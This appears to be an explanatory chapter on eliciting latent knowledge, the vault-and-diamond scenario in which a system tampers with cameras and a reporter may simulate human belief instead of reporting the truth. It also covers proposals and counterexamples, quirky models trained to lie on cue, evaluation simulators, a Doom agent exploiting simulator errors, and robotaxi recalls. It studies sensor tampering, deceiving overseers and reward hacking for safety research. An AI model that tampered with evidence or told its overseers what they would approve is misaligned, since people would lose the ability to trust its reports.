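The predictor has to account for the screen to forecast the footage correctly after the screen goes up. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect its latent state to contain some information about the tampering. They propose adding a reporter, a module that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Getting the reporter to use that information is the problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

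### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

People can label training examples reliably only when they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues suggest generating these examples by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would give correct answers on all these examples.

A direct translator reports what the latent state implies about the world. Suppose the latent state records what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and outputs the description that matches them.

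A human simulator states what a person would believe after seeing the forecast footage. It needs only the footage and the actions, and ignores the rest of the latent state.

| What happens | Forecast footage | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
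| A robber takes it behind a badly fitting screen | Diamond with a visible edge around it | No | No |
| A robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames | Diamond | No | Yes |

Let $z$ be the latent state, $v(z)$ the forecast footage and $a$ the actions. The translator computes $t(z)$ and the simulator computes $h(v(z), a)$. If $C$ is the set of cases that people judge correctly from the footage and the actions, then

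$$t(z) = h(v(z), a) \quad \text{for every case in } C.$$

All the training examples come from $C$, so both reporters fit them equally well. Perturbation tests can't distinguish the reporters either if people judge the outcome from the same footage. Passing these tests shows only that a reporter is right about cases people can check.

Labelling errors make the problem worse by making training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people mistake a glass copy for the diamond in 2 of 100 training examples. The simulator matches all 100 labels, while the translator matches 98. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because the ambiguity remains even when every label is right.

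No experiment could settle the disagreement in the example of the lamp and the hidden coin. But here the disputed fact is ordinary, and someone could walk into the vault and look. Christiano and colleagues treat such a visitor as another sensor. They worry most about the case in which the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

### Staging a theft that the observer misses

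A test can go beyond $C$ if someone knows the truth in some other way. Christiano and colleagues consider a trusted operator who deliberately tampers with the vault and labels the result, while an observer sees only the footage and the actions. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

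However, a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, also gives the right answer. That reporter would still miss an attack that uses physics no one knows, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. A staged theft can therefore rule out only reporters that simulate people who would have missed the theft.

AI assistants could help the operator devise harder tests, but Christiano and colleagues expect a gap to remain. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, may find useful facts about the world more efficiently than any process that also makes people understand them.

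How much this matters depends on the threat. If the only realistic thieves are people, a reporter that passes well-designed tests with staged thefts may be good enough, whichever kind it is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the system becomes, so they reject any proposal if they can describe a plausible way it could fail, even an unlikely one.

### Adding sensors instead of removing them

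Adding an input channel is another way to make more cases checkable. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several versions of this idea and a possible failure for each, but doesn't estimate how likely the failures are. The center, where Christiano and Xu worked, studies how to make advanced AI systems safe.

The simplest version holds out some sensors. The vault's owners install a seismograph and extra cameras but don't train the predictor to forecast their readings. They show these readings to people before those people answer questions. If the seismograph registers footsteps while the main camera shows an empty room, people will suspect a theft. A human simulator that considers only the main camera's footage will then give the wrong answer.

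The Alignment Research Center objects that a better human simulator could also forecast the extra readings and work out what a person would conclude from all of them. A capable system might notice the seismograph or infer its presence from the owners' past behaviour. If it were unsure whether a sensor exists, it could still include a guess at the reading.

Held-out sensors still help testers find out what happened in the vault. If a reporter contradicts a seismograph that nobody has tampered with, the tester has probably found an error. But if the two agree, the reporter might still be simulating a person who has a seismograph rather than reporting what the model knows.

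#### Sensors that nobody built

No one can install every possible sensor. A more ambitious proposal is to train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, using sensors that people chose at random and installed. People then ask the model to predict the readings of many sensors they never built, hoping that at least one would expose a theft.

One objection is that every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor. A capable model may be able to tell that a newly described sensor doesn't exist. The description is then evidence that something strange has happened to the data, and the model may forecast strange data instead of what the sensor would have shown. In the notation for interventions, with $r$ for the reading and $s$ for the sensor, the model has learned

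$$P(r \mid s \text{ is described}), \quad \text{while people want} \quad P(r \mid do(\text{install } s)).$$

Random installation makes the two equal in the training data. They can come apart once people describe sensors without installing them.

The other objection is that the missing sensor might not have helped. The Alignment Research Center imagines an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies and fake the result of any experiment. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce the sound of the shell cracking and make a yolk. A simpler system could search for sensors and tamper with every one it found. A correct prediction of what a hypothetical sensor would show would then be a prediction of the false reading.

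There are reasonable replies to both objections. The testers could include the steps for building a sensor in the sequence of actions, making the question an ordinary forecast of what follows an action. They could also try out each sensor design beforehand in scenes where they know the truth. The tiny machines have to reach a sensor before they can interfere with it, so a small enough sensor in the right place should register them on the way. The range of signals worth measuring may be large but finite. A sensor could even run a perturbation test inside the predictor's forecast by combining a disturbance with a measurement, for example by having a bystander walk into the room and recording what happens to them.

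Building the sensor within the forecast helps with the first objection, but a robber who notices the building work may behave differently, so the forecast doesn't show what the sensor would have recorded during the theft that takes place without it. The reply about tiny machines depends on finding the right place and time to look, and people would probably need another AI system to search for them.

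#### Experiments after the fact

People could also wait until the plan has finished and then run an experiment. Another AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine to show that the pedestal is empty. This fails if the system has already corrupted the instruments or machinery used in the experiment. Using the system's own sensors and motors seems safer because the system relies on them, but it may have built other tools by then, or it may hide the information it needs in footage that looks harmless to people.

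An experiment can also create the evidence it was supposed to find. An AI required to produce proof of tampering could tamper with a sensor itself, whether or not the vault had been robbed. One possible safeguard is to count the steps the AI needs to produce something suspicious, assuming that exposing old tampering is quicker than tampering afresh. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which this assumption fails. If tampering for $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo, a 200-step effort takes 10 steps to expose, but a 2,100-step effort takes 200, which is longer than the roughly 100 steps a simple new act of tampering requires. The step count would therefore miss the most thorough tampering.

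#### Changing the plan slightly

Another proposal is to perturb the actions themselves. A robber who puts a false picture on a screen has to choose the picture. A small change to the plan might make the screen show something impossible, and people would then recognise that the original plan involved a screen too.

This test works only if plans survive small changes. The Alignment Research Center describes a system that begins by installing a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code. Changing one action then stops the system, so the tester sees no tampering. More ordinary plans can have the same problem if their early steps prepare for particular later ones, because changing either ruins the plan. A suspicious result is still informative, but if the test finds nothing, that may only mean the change broke the plan.

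### Looking for a dependence on the hidden state

The two reporters depend on different things, which suggests testing directly what each one depends on. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

One group of proposals compared two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond in place and one without it. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, while a direct translator does not. The proposals would therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the hidden state. Let $A$ be the answer, $Z$ the latent state and $V$ the footage and actions. The reward could be the information that the answer carries about the latent state once the footage and actions are known,

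$$I(A; Z \mid V),$$

which is zero for an ordinary human simulator.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the footage would estimate a 10% chance of a hidden theft, and thefts do happen in 10% of such cases. This reporter answers "no" in 10% of cases, but irrelevant details of the latent state determine which ones. Its answers carry 0.47 bits of information about the latent state, as many as the direct translator's, but it catches only a tenth of the thefts.

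A tester who staged both worlds would soon expose this reporter by checking whether its answer changed in the right direction. Without that comparison, the answer's sensitivity to the hidden state shows only that something in that state affects the answer.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example by letting it reconstruct the latent state. This reward is harder to earn with random answers. But a reporter could still earn it by encoding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

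Masking parts of the input is the proposal closest to removing a channel. If a clue people could use is sometimes missing from the data, a human simulator must infer whether the clue was there to predict their answer. The Alignment Research Center replies that a simulator could account for its own uncertainty and give people's most likely answer. Like blanking a camera, masking makes the task harder without showing which method the reporter uses.

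A proposal by Sam Marks changes one condition gradually. A robber takes 1 second to put up a screen, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen appears between two frames of video. The diamond is gone every time. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator should answer much the same throughout, while a human simulator answers "no" nine times and then switches to "yes". This is a good test if the tester stages the thefts. Using it as a general training rule requires a measure of how similar two worlds are, and the latent state may not provide one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the latent state only slightly, even though the world it describes is very different.

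### Using the reporter to edit the predictor

Abram Demski's proposal resembles editing Othello boards inside a network. Testers pick a question and an answer that differs from the reporter's, such as "No, the diamond isn't on the pedestal." They make the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter give that answer, rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, and ask the reporter more questions. If its answers describe a coherent world without the diamond, the reporter seems to have found the part of the latent state that represents the diamond.

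The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that would pass without finding it. This reporter monitors one fixed part of the latent state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the footage. When someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering on that assumption. Altering the signal is a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's representation of the room, so the procedure selects it.

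In the Othello experiments, researchers compared the network's own predicted moves with the rules of the game. This proposal lacks such a check, because people judge only the reporter's answers. A tester could also require the forecast footage to show an empty pedestal. But the smallest change might then be to the footage itself, and a human simulator would answer "no" because the pedestal looked empty.

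### Is the diamond in the latent state at all?

These proposals all assume that the latent state contains the answer in a form that someone could extract. Some researchers are optimistic about this because they expect good predictors to use many of the same concepts as people. They call these concepts natural abstractions. An object is worth representing because one set of facts about it helps to predict many observations. For video frames $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ and a summary $F$ of what they share, this means that

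$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid F) \approx \prod_i P(X_i \mid F),$$

so once the summary is known, one frame reveals little more about the others.

A scratch on the diamond shows how this could expose a screen. While the camera is filming the real diamond, a scratch in an early frame predicts the same scratch in later ones. If the predictor forecasts that a screen showing a generic diamond will go up, an early scratch no longer affects its forecast of the later frames. A tester could add a scratch to the early footage and check whether that forecast changes. The test would fail if the robber used a recording of the real diamond, because the recording would include the scratch. There is also no finished method for splitting the summary into separate objects, so the diamond, the wall and the lighting would be mixed together.

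A more pessimistic argument is that the predictor may not represent the real diamond at all, in which case even a perfect translator could not report on it. Suppose a plan permanently feeds the camera the footage it would have recorded if nothing had happened. The real diamond no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use its existing representation of a diamond to forecast the false footage. The direct translator would then answer "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where the real one was.

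Asking whether anyone has tampered with the camera might solve this if the predictor has to represent the tampering. But if the plan builds a smarter AI, the predictor can't foresee what that AI will do, only that the camera will go on showing a diamond, much as a chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. People would then have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the camera, and there might always be another question they hadn't thought of.

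Real predictors could plausibly work this way, given how soon Xie and Alanwar's readout lost the hidden ball in V-JEPA 2's predictions, but this argument doesn't establish that they do. The argument also falls partly outside ELK as Christiano and colleagues define it, because they require only that the reporter not give an answer when the system clearly has the information for a better one. The gap is dangerous mainly when the planner uses information that the predictor lacks. A single network with separate outputs for planning, forecasting and reporting would give the reporter access to more of that information.

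### Predictions that hold for an unusual reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center later proposed a method that doesn't require finding the diamond in the latent state. The method starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would work out why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these cases, then check whether the same explanation holds in a new case.

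Normally, a diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between frames, the forecast footage stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as unusual, because the arrangement continued through the robber's skill rather than its own stability.

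This differs from checking for unusual inputs. A strange scene can produce a forecast for the normal reason, and an ordinary-looking scene can produce one for a new reason. To measure the difference, let $f(x)$ be the output of interest for input $x$, such as how strongly the predictor forecasts a diamond. For a new case $x^*$, the method asks how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary in the trusted cases.

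The main obstacle is the lack of a satisfactory definition of an explanation for a network's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center was still working on one when it made the proposal, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible in practice. An unusual reason can also be harmless. If a guard takes the diamond out for cleaning and puts it back, the normal explanation fails although the diamond is safe, so an alarm would have to lead to further checks.

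The proposal includes small, checkable worlds. In one, a robot moves around a grid with walls, rocks and a diamond on a pressure plate, while two cameras report colours and the plate reports weight. After 200 steps, a robber starts trying to push the diamond off the grid. This tests whether a detector can distinguish a diamond that stayed in place from a diamond-coloured rock in front of the cameras combined with another object of the right weight on the plate.

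Another small problem uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors lie 50 cells apart along a diagonal. A glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, takes 200 steps to get from one to the other. In training, two readings 200 steps apart always come from a single glider. The detector then has to recognise when two separate gliders produce readings with the same timing. The Alignment Research Center expects ordinary training to solve these small problems, because nothing in them makes a human simulator easier to learn than a direct translator. The problems would mainly test whether explanations can be used to solve them.

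### A proof that no guarantee exists

Friedl, Ward and colleagues ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) whether any training method can guarantee honest answers. They represent the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that also marks a system's decisions and rewards.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts the linesmen and repeats their mistake is honest but not truthful. Under technical conditions taken from Richens and Everitt, if a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, the truthful answer is also the honest one, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

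The impossibility theorem makes these assumptions:

- People and the system describe the world with the same variables, and every question asks for the value of one of them.
- The system is right about what it observes.
- Rewards during training depend only on things people can observe.
- The judge who evaluates the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions.
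- As far as the developers know, training may produce any system that performs optimally in the training conditions.

Under these assumptions, training may produce a system that gives the answers the judge would approve instead of honest ones. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator, since the judge needn't be human. In simplified form, let $D$ be the system's answer, $Y$ the truth and $E$ the judge's opinion. The system's goal could be to make $D = Y$ or to make $D = E$. If $E = Y$ throughout training, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the rewards which one the system has acquired. The goals lead to different answers when the judge is wrong.

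A companion theorem shows that if a judge makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. The people who mistook glass copies for the diamond made mistakes of this kind. Unpredictable mistakes do not necessarily have this effect.

The impossibility theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but a training method could still produce one nearly every time. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, that training can end with any optimal system. If one of those systems is dishonest, training can end with it. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, but developers may not know which. The theorem also assumes that the system and people use the same variables, so it doesn't cover the harder case in which their concepts don't match.

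One of the three ways around the theorem is to use a judge who is right in every condition. Better sensors help. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather system whose wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If people check the system's answers against another weather station, its best strategy is to ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from other readings. But sensors don't help if people can't interpret their readings. A drone's operator may receive all its lidar points and still be unable to tell what shape they form.

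Another way is training that prefers honest systems among those that perform equally well. Christiano and colleagues had already tried to design such a preference:

- **Simplicity.** A translator needs only a dictionary from the latent state to human concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the latent state is very complicated, the dictionary could be the larger of the two.
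- **Speed.** A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to reason from the footage again. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for a simulator to work out.
- **Using early results.** A translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the theft happens, while a simulator has to wait for the footage. But suppose a robber disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. It is then clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen.
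- **Consistency.** People can compare answers across similar cases, such as two nearly identical thefts of which only one is visible. A simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent too.

Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out speed, and it was the approach they were most hopeful about, particularly with training questions that are hard for a simulator. Researchers have begun to test the remaining way around the theorem, which is feedback that depends on the system's internal state as well as its answers.

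### Language models trained to err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give wrong answers although the right ones are available inside them. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models in all. Each model learned to answer correctly when the question contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

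The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations. A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because for her the two are the same. They differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probe on those shows which one it learned. This is the ELK ambiguity on a small scale, except that the testers know every answer.

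Mallen and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared each probe with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and a ceiling, from a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

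The best method compared the model's activations for a question followed by "true" and the same question followed by "false". It recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's. It still recovered 75% when trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Probes on the middle layers carried over best, while probes on later layers were less predictable.

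In these models, a probe trained on ambiguous data usually learned the correct answer. This is encouraging and doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only a guarantee. But the experiment couldn't distinguish a probe for what is true from the most worrying alternative, a probe for what a well-informed person would believe. People know the answers to all these questions, so the two probes would get identical scores. The fine-tuning had also taught each model the correct answers in a form people use, and a predictor of camera footage might represent a theft quite differently.

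Mallen and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which detected untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95 without any labelled examples. This supports the idea behind the Alignment Research Center's proposal, but the detectors were standard statistical ones and didn't explain the model's behaviour. Every untruthful case also contained the name Bob, a cue that would be missing in a real theft.

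Fabien Roger and colleagues used a setup closer to the vault example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). As Mallen and colleagues describe it, they trained models to predict several stand-ins for an outcome, much as a camera image stands in for the diamond. They then tested whether probes and fine-tuning could recover the real outcome after training only on cases in which the stand-ins were accurate. They didn't teach the models the true outcomes first, so a failure could mean that the model lacked the information or that the method couldn't extract it. The "quirky" models did contain the information, because a probe trained on correct labels could read it from the last layer with an AUROC of about 0.86 for Bob's questions, almost the same as for Alice's.

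*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes changing what a language model learns to imitate by telling it during training how good each evaluator is, from weak to strong oversight. When using the model, people would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar scheme in 2022, with labels numbered by how carefully people had produced them. It objected that a model could learn how the labels at each level were produced. Because no training label comes from an ideal evaluator, the model could treat a request for such a label as a mistake in the data, much as it might treat the description of a sensor that nobody built.

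## Deployed systems and the case for testing first

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco while driverless taxis were on the road, which amounted to an unplanned perturbation test of a whole fleet. Such cases show how systems respond to changed conditions in real use. The evidence is limited, though, because companies and regulators describe what the cars did and sometimes what they detected, but rarely what their software represented internally.

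### Dark traffic lights

People expect a driver to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars follow the same rule, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of a power cut in San Francisco. Sometimes, though, a car sends the company a confirmation request before it moves. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, so many requests arrived at once. Replies fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

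A small increase in demand can produce a long queue. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, the team keeps up, but if 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 every minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting and the next one will wait 12 minutes.

A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have revealed nothing wrong, because the car would have stopped, sent a confirmation request, received a quick reply and driven on. Testers would have had to vary the number of cars that needed help at the same time to expose the problem. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. If Waymo is right that the cars recognised the dark signals, this was mainly a failure of operations. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or stranded cars, so the 7,000 crossings can't be turned into a failure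 rate.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car independently.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, though it leaves more decisions to the cars' software.

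### Glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles poor visibility, a changed condition that affects the sensors directly. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

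People expect a driver in fog to see less far, become less certain and slow down. The warning also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, or about 67 mph. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react covers 60 m before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75 \text{ m},$$

for a total of 135 m. If fog limits the cameras to 60 m, a stopped car comes into view 2 seconds before impact. An alert triggered by that car would be too late, so the software has to recognise the fog itself.

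A perturbation test could plausibly have caught this. Fog and glare are common, people can say in advance how they should affect driving, and a tester can compare the same road with and without them. On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the data that such a test would produce, including the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance in poor visibility to differ from performance in ideal conditions. NHTSA also asked for any validation Tesla did in poor visibility before or after it switched to cameras alone, so it isn't yet clear how much testing Tesla did.

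Even a perfect fog detector would be of little use if drivers didn't notice its alert, and only tests with drivers could show whether they do. In the same letter, the agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about changes that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

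Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025 it announced another change, which it said would eliminate the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when that change had reached customers or which cars had it.

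The defect remains an allegation. NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and the timeline through October in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) shows no resulting recall. The investigation also has no comparison group, so nine crashes in poor visibility don't show how often FSD handled fog correctly, or how often people driving without it crash in the same fog.

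### Flood water and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the recall of 3,791 vehicles. The Next Web (2026) reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

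This car might have passed a test of whether it could detect flood water, because it registered the hazard but chose the wrong response. A test of its behaviour could also have missed the error if the tester had specified only that the car should go slower, just as the judge in STEVO-Bench uses directions of change. People expect a car to stop before water that it may not be able to cross. A tester who had written down "0 mph" and compared the dry road with the flooded one should have found the problem.

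That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. In May it was still developing a permanent remedy. The interim measure keeps cars away from flooding but does not correct how they respond when they encounter it.

A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerns road works. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into closed lanes. According to Waymo, the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the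 construction zone, or both.

A perturbation test could separate those explanations by placing the same cones on the same road with and without the other hazard:

| What the car does | Other hazard absent | Other hazard present |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the zone and ranks it correctly | Stays out | Stays out |
| Recognises the zone but ranks it too low | Stays out | Enters |
| Does not recognise the zone | Enters | Enters |

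The last row assumes that nothing else keeps the car in its lane. Road works are foreseeable, so a tester could have run this comparison before release. The April failures involved signs at ramps and the May failures involved cones between lanes, which suggests that a repair for one kind of closure did not fix the other. Testing the repaired software only on the Phoenix ramps would have provided poor evidence of how it would handle cones.

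Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

In both recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, because they ran the same software. By contrast, one human driver misjudging a flood is only weak evidence that the next driver would make the same mistake.

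### Why planning makes errors more common

A planner encounters a predictor's errors more often than someone who only watches its forecasts. This is because the planner selects plans that look good, and a bad plan looks good when the predictor errs in its favour.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans. Five are good, and the predictor rates all of them as good. The other 995 are bad, but the predictor rates 1% of them as good.

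| | Look good | Look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 5 | 0 |
| Bad plans | about 10 | about 985 |

The predictor is right about 99% of the plans. Yet about 15 plans look good and about 10 of those are bad, so a planner that picks one of the 15 at random picks a bad plan two thirds of the time. If $g$ is the share of good plans and $f$ the share of bad plans that the predictor misjudges, the share of bad plans among those that look good is

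$$\frac{f(1-g)}{g + f(1-g)}.$$

The answer depends heavily on $g$. If 100 of the 1,000 plans were good, about 9 bad ones would also look good, and the planner would choose a bad plan only 8% of the time. The danger is greatest for difficult tasks, where few plans work.

A longer search can lead a planner to choose a worse plan. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a fault that makes its forecast look better than that of any genuinely good plan. A planner that compares 100 randomly drawn plans has about a 1% chance of including one with the fault. If it compares 100,000, it will almost certainly include one and choose it for its high forecast. But when errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, a longer search usually finds a better plan, though the forecast for that plan tends to be too optimistic.

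Standard test reports don't show this problem. A tester who draws cases at random from the 1,000 plans will correctly measure 99% accuracy but learn little about the 15 that matter. Testing the plans the planner selects is more informative and requires far fewer cases.

A second check helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. If another predictor independently passes 1% of bad plans and all the good ones, then on average only 0.1 of the 10 bad plans will pass both checks, and about 2% of the plans that pass both will be bad. If the second predictor shares half of the first one's errors, about 5 bad plans will pass along with the 5 good ones, and the planner will still be wrong half the time. Two networks trained on the same footage may well share many of their errors.

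Better forecasts wouldn't solve everything. In the vault scenario, the planner could lose the diamond even though every forecast was accurate.

### Agents that exploit a learned simulator

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration of the selection problem in *World Models* (2018). They used a game based on *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a predictor on recordings of random play, then trained an agent entirely inside the predictor's forecasts.

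The agent found ways to move that kept the predicted monsters from ever firing, and sometimes it could even make a fireball disappear as it formed. These tricks don't work in the actual game. The predictor's training data contained no movements like these, and its forecasts for them were wrong in ways that helped the agent.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by adding randomness to the forecasts, which made such tricks unreliable. They controlled the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature and trained a separate agent at each temperature.

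| Temperature | Average score in the predictor | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored about 210 in the real game, so the agent with the highest simulated score had learned nothing useful. Anyone who chose among the five agents by simulated score would have picked the worst one. Too much randomness also hurt, because it made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The researchers had to run the agents in the real game to find out that 1.15 was the best setting.

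Chen and Zhu (2026) survey learned simulators in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* and warn that agents trained on unconstrained forecasts may exploit a model's artefacts and learn no transferable skills. They distinguish blurred textures, which only look bad, from errors such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. The blur may not affect a planner, but the planner could come to rely on the second kind of error.

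The common safeguard is to mark down plans whose forecasts are uncertain. Let $\hat V(a)$ be the predicted value of plan $a$ and $u(a)$ an estimate of the predictor's uncertainty about it. The planner then maximises

$$\hat V(a) - \lambda\, u(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. Chen and Zhu describe a system called WM-VAE that penalises states unlike the training data, and another, WHALE, that tries to keep the agent within the range of behaviour where the predictor is reliable.

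This works only if the predictor's estimated uncertainty is high when its forecast is wrong. Engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. If none of the training footage showed an event continuing out of view, all the predictors might forecast that it stops, and the estimated uncertainty would be low despite the error. A perturbation test can find such an error because it compares forecasts with what people expect instead of with each other.

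Some systems improve themselves by retraining on their own forecasts, which could make their errors permanent. Chen and Zhu warn that without physical constraints, such a system may settle on a world that is consistent but physically impossible. In their example, a system that had "forgotten" friction would produce more training examples without friction.

### Testing robots and cars inside a world model

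Developers also use learned world models to test policies, the programs that choose a robot's or a car's actions. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should do most of their training and testing in a learned model and act in the real world mainly to collect data and run final checks. Real trials are slow and expensive, and some are dangerous. For example, an agent learning to use a computer could move real money if it practised on someone's live account.

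In a typical robotics version, a video generator shows the result of each action, the policy chooses the next action based on that picture, and a vision-language model decides whether the robot succeeded. The estimated success rate is the average of those decisions over many tasks. Yang describes a system, WorldGym, that also creates new test tasks by editing objects into a picture of the scene.

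Every part of this arrangement can introduce errors. The generator can show the wrong outcome, the judge can misread the video, and the tasks can leave out conditions that matter. In Zhang and colleagues' driving example, the generated video may leave out a car about to come out of a side street, and a reckless policy would then pass.

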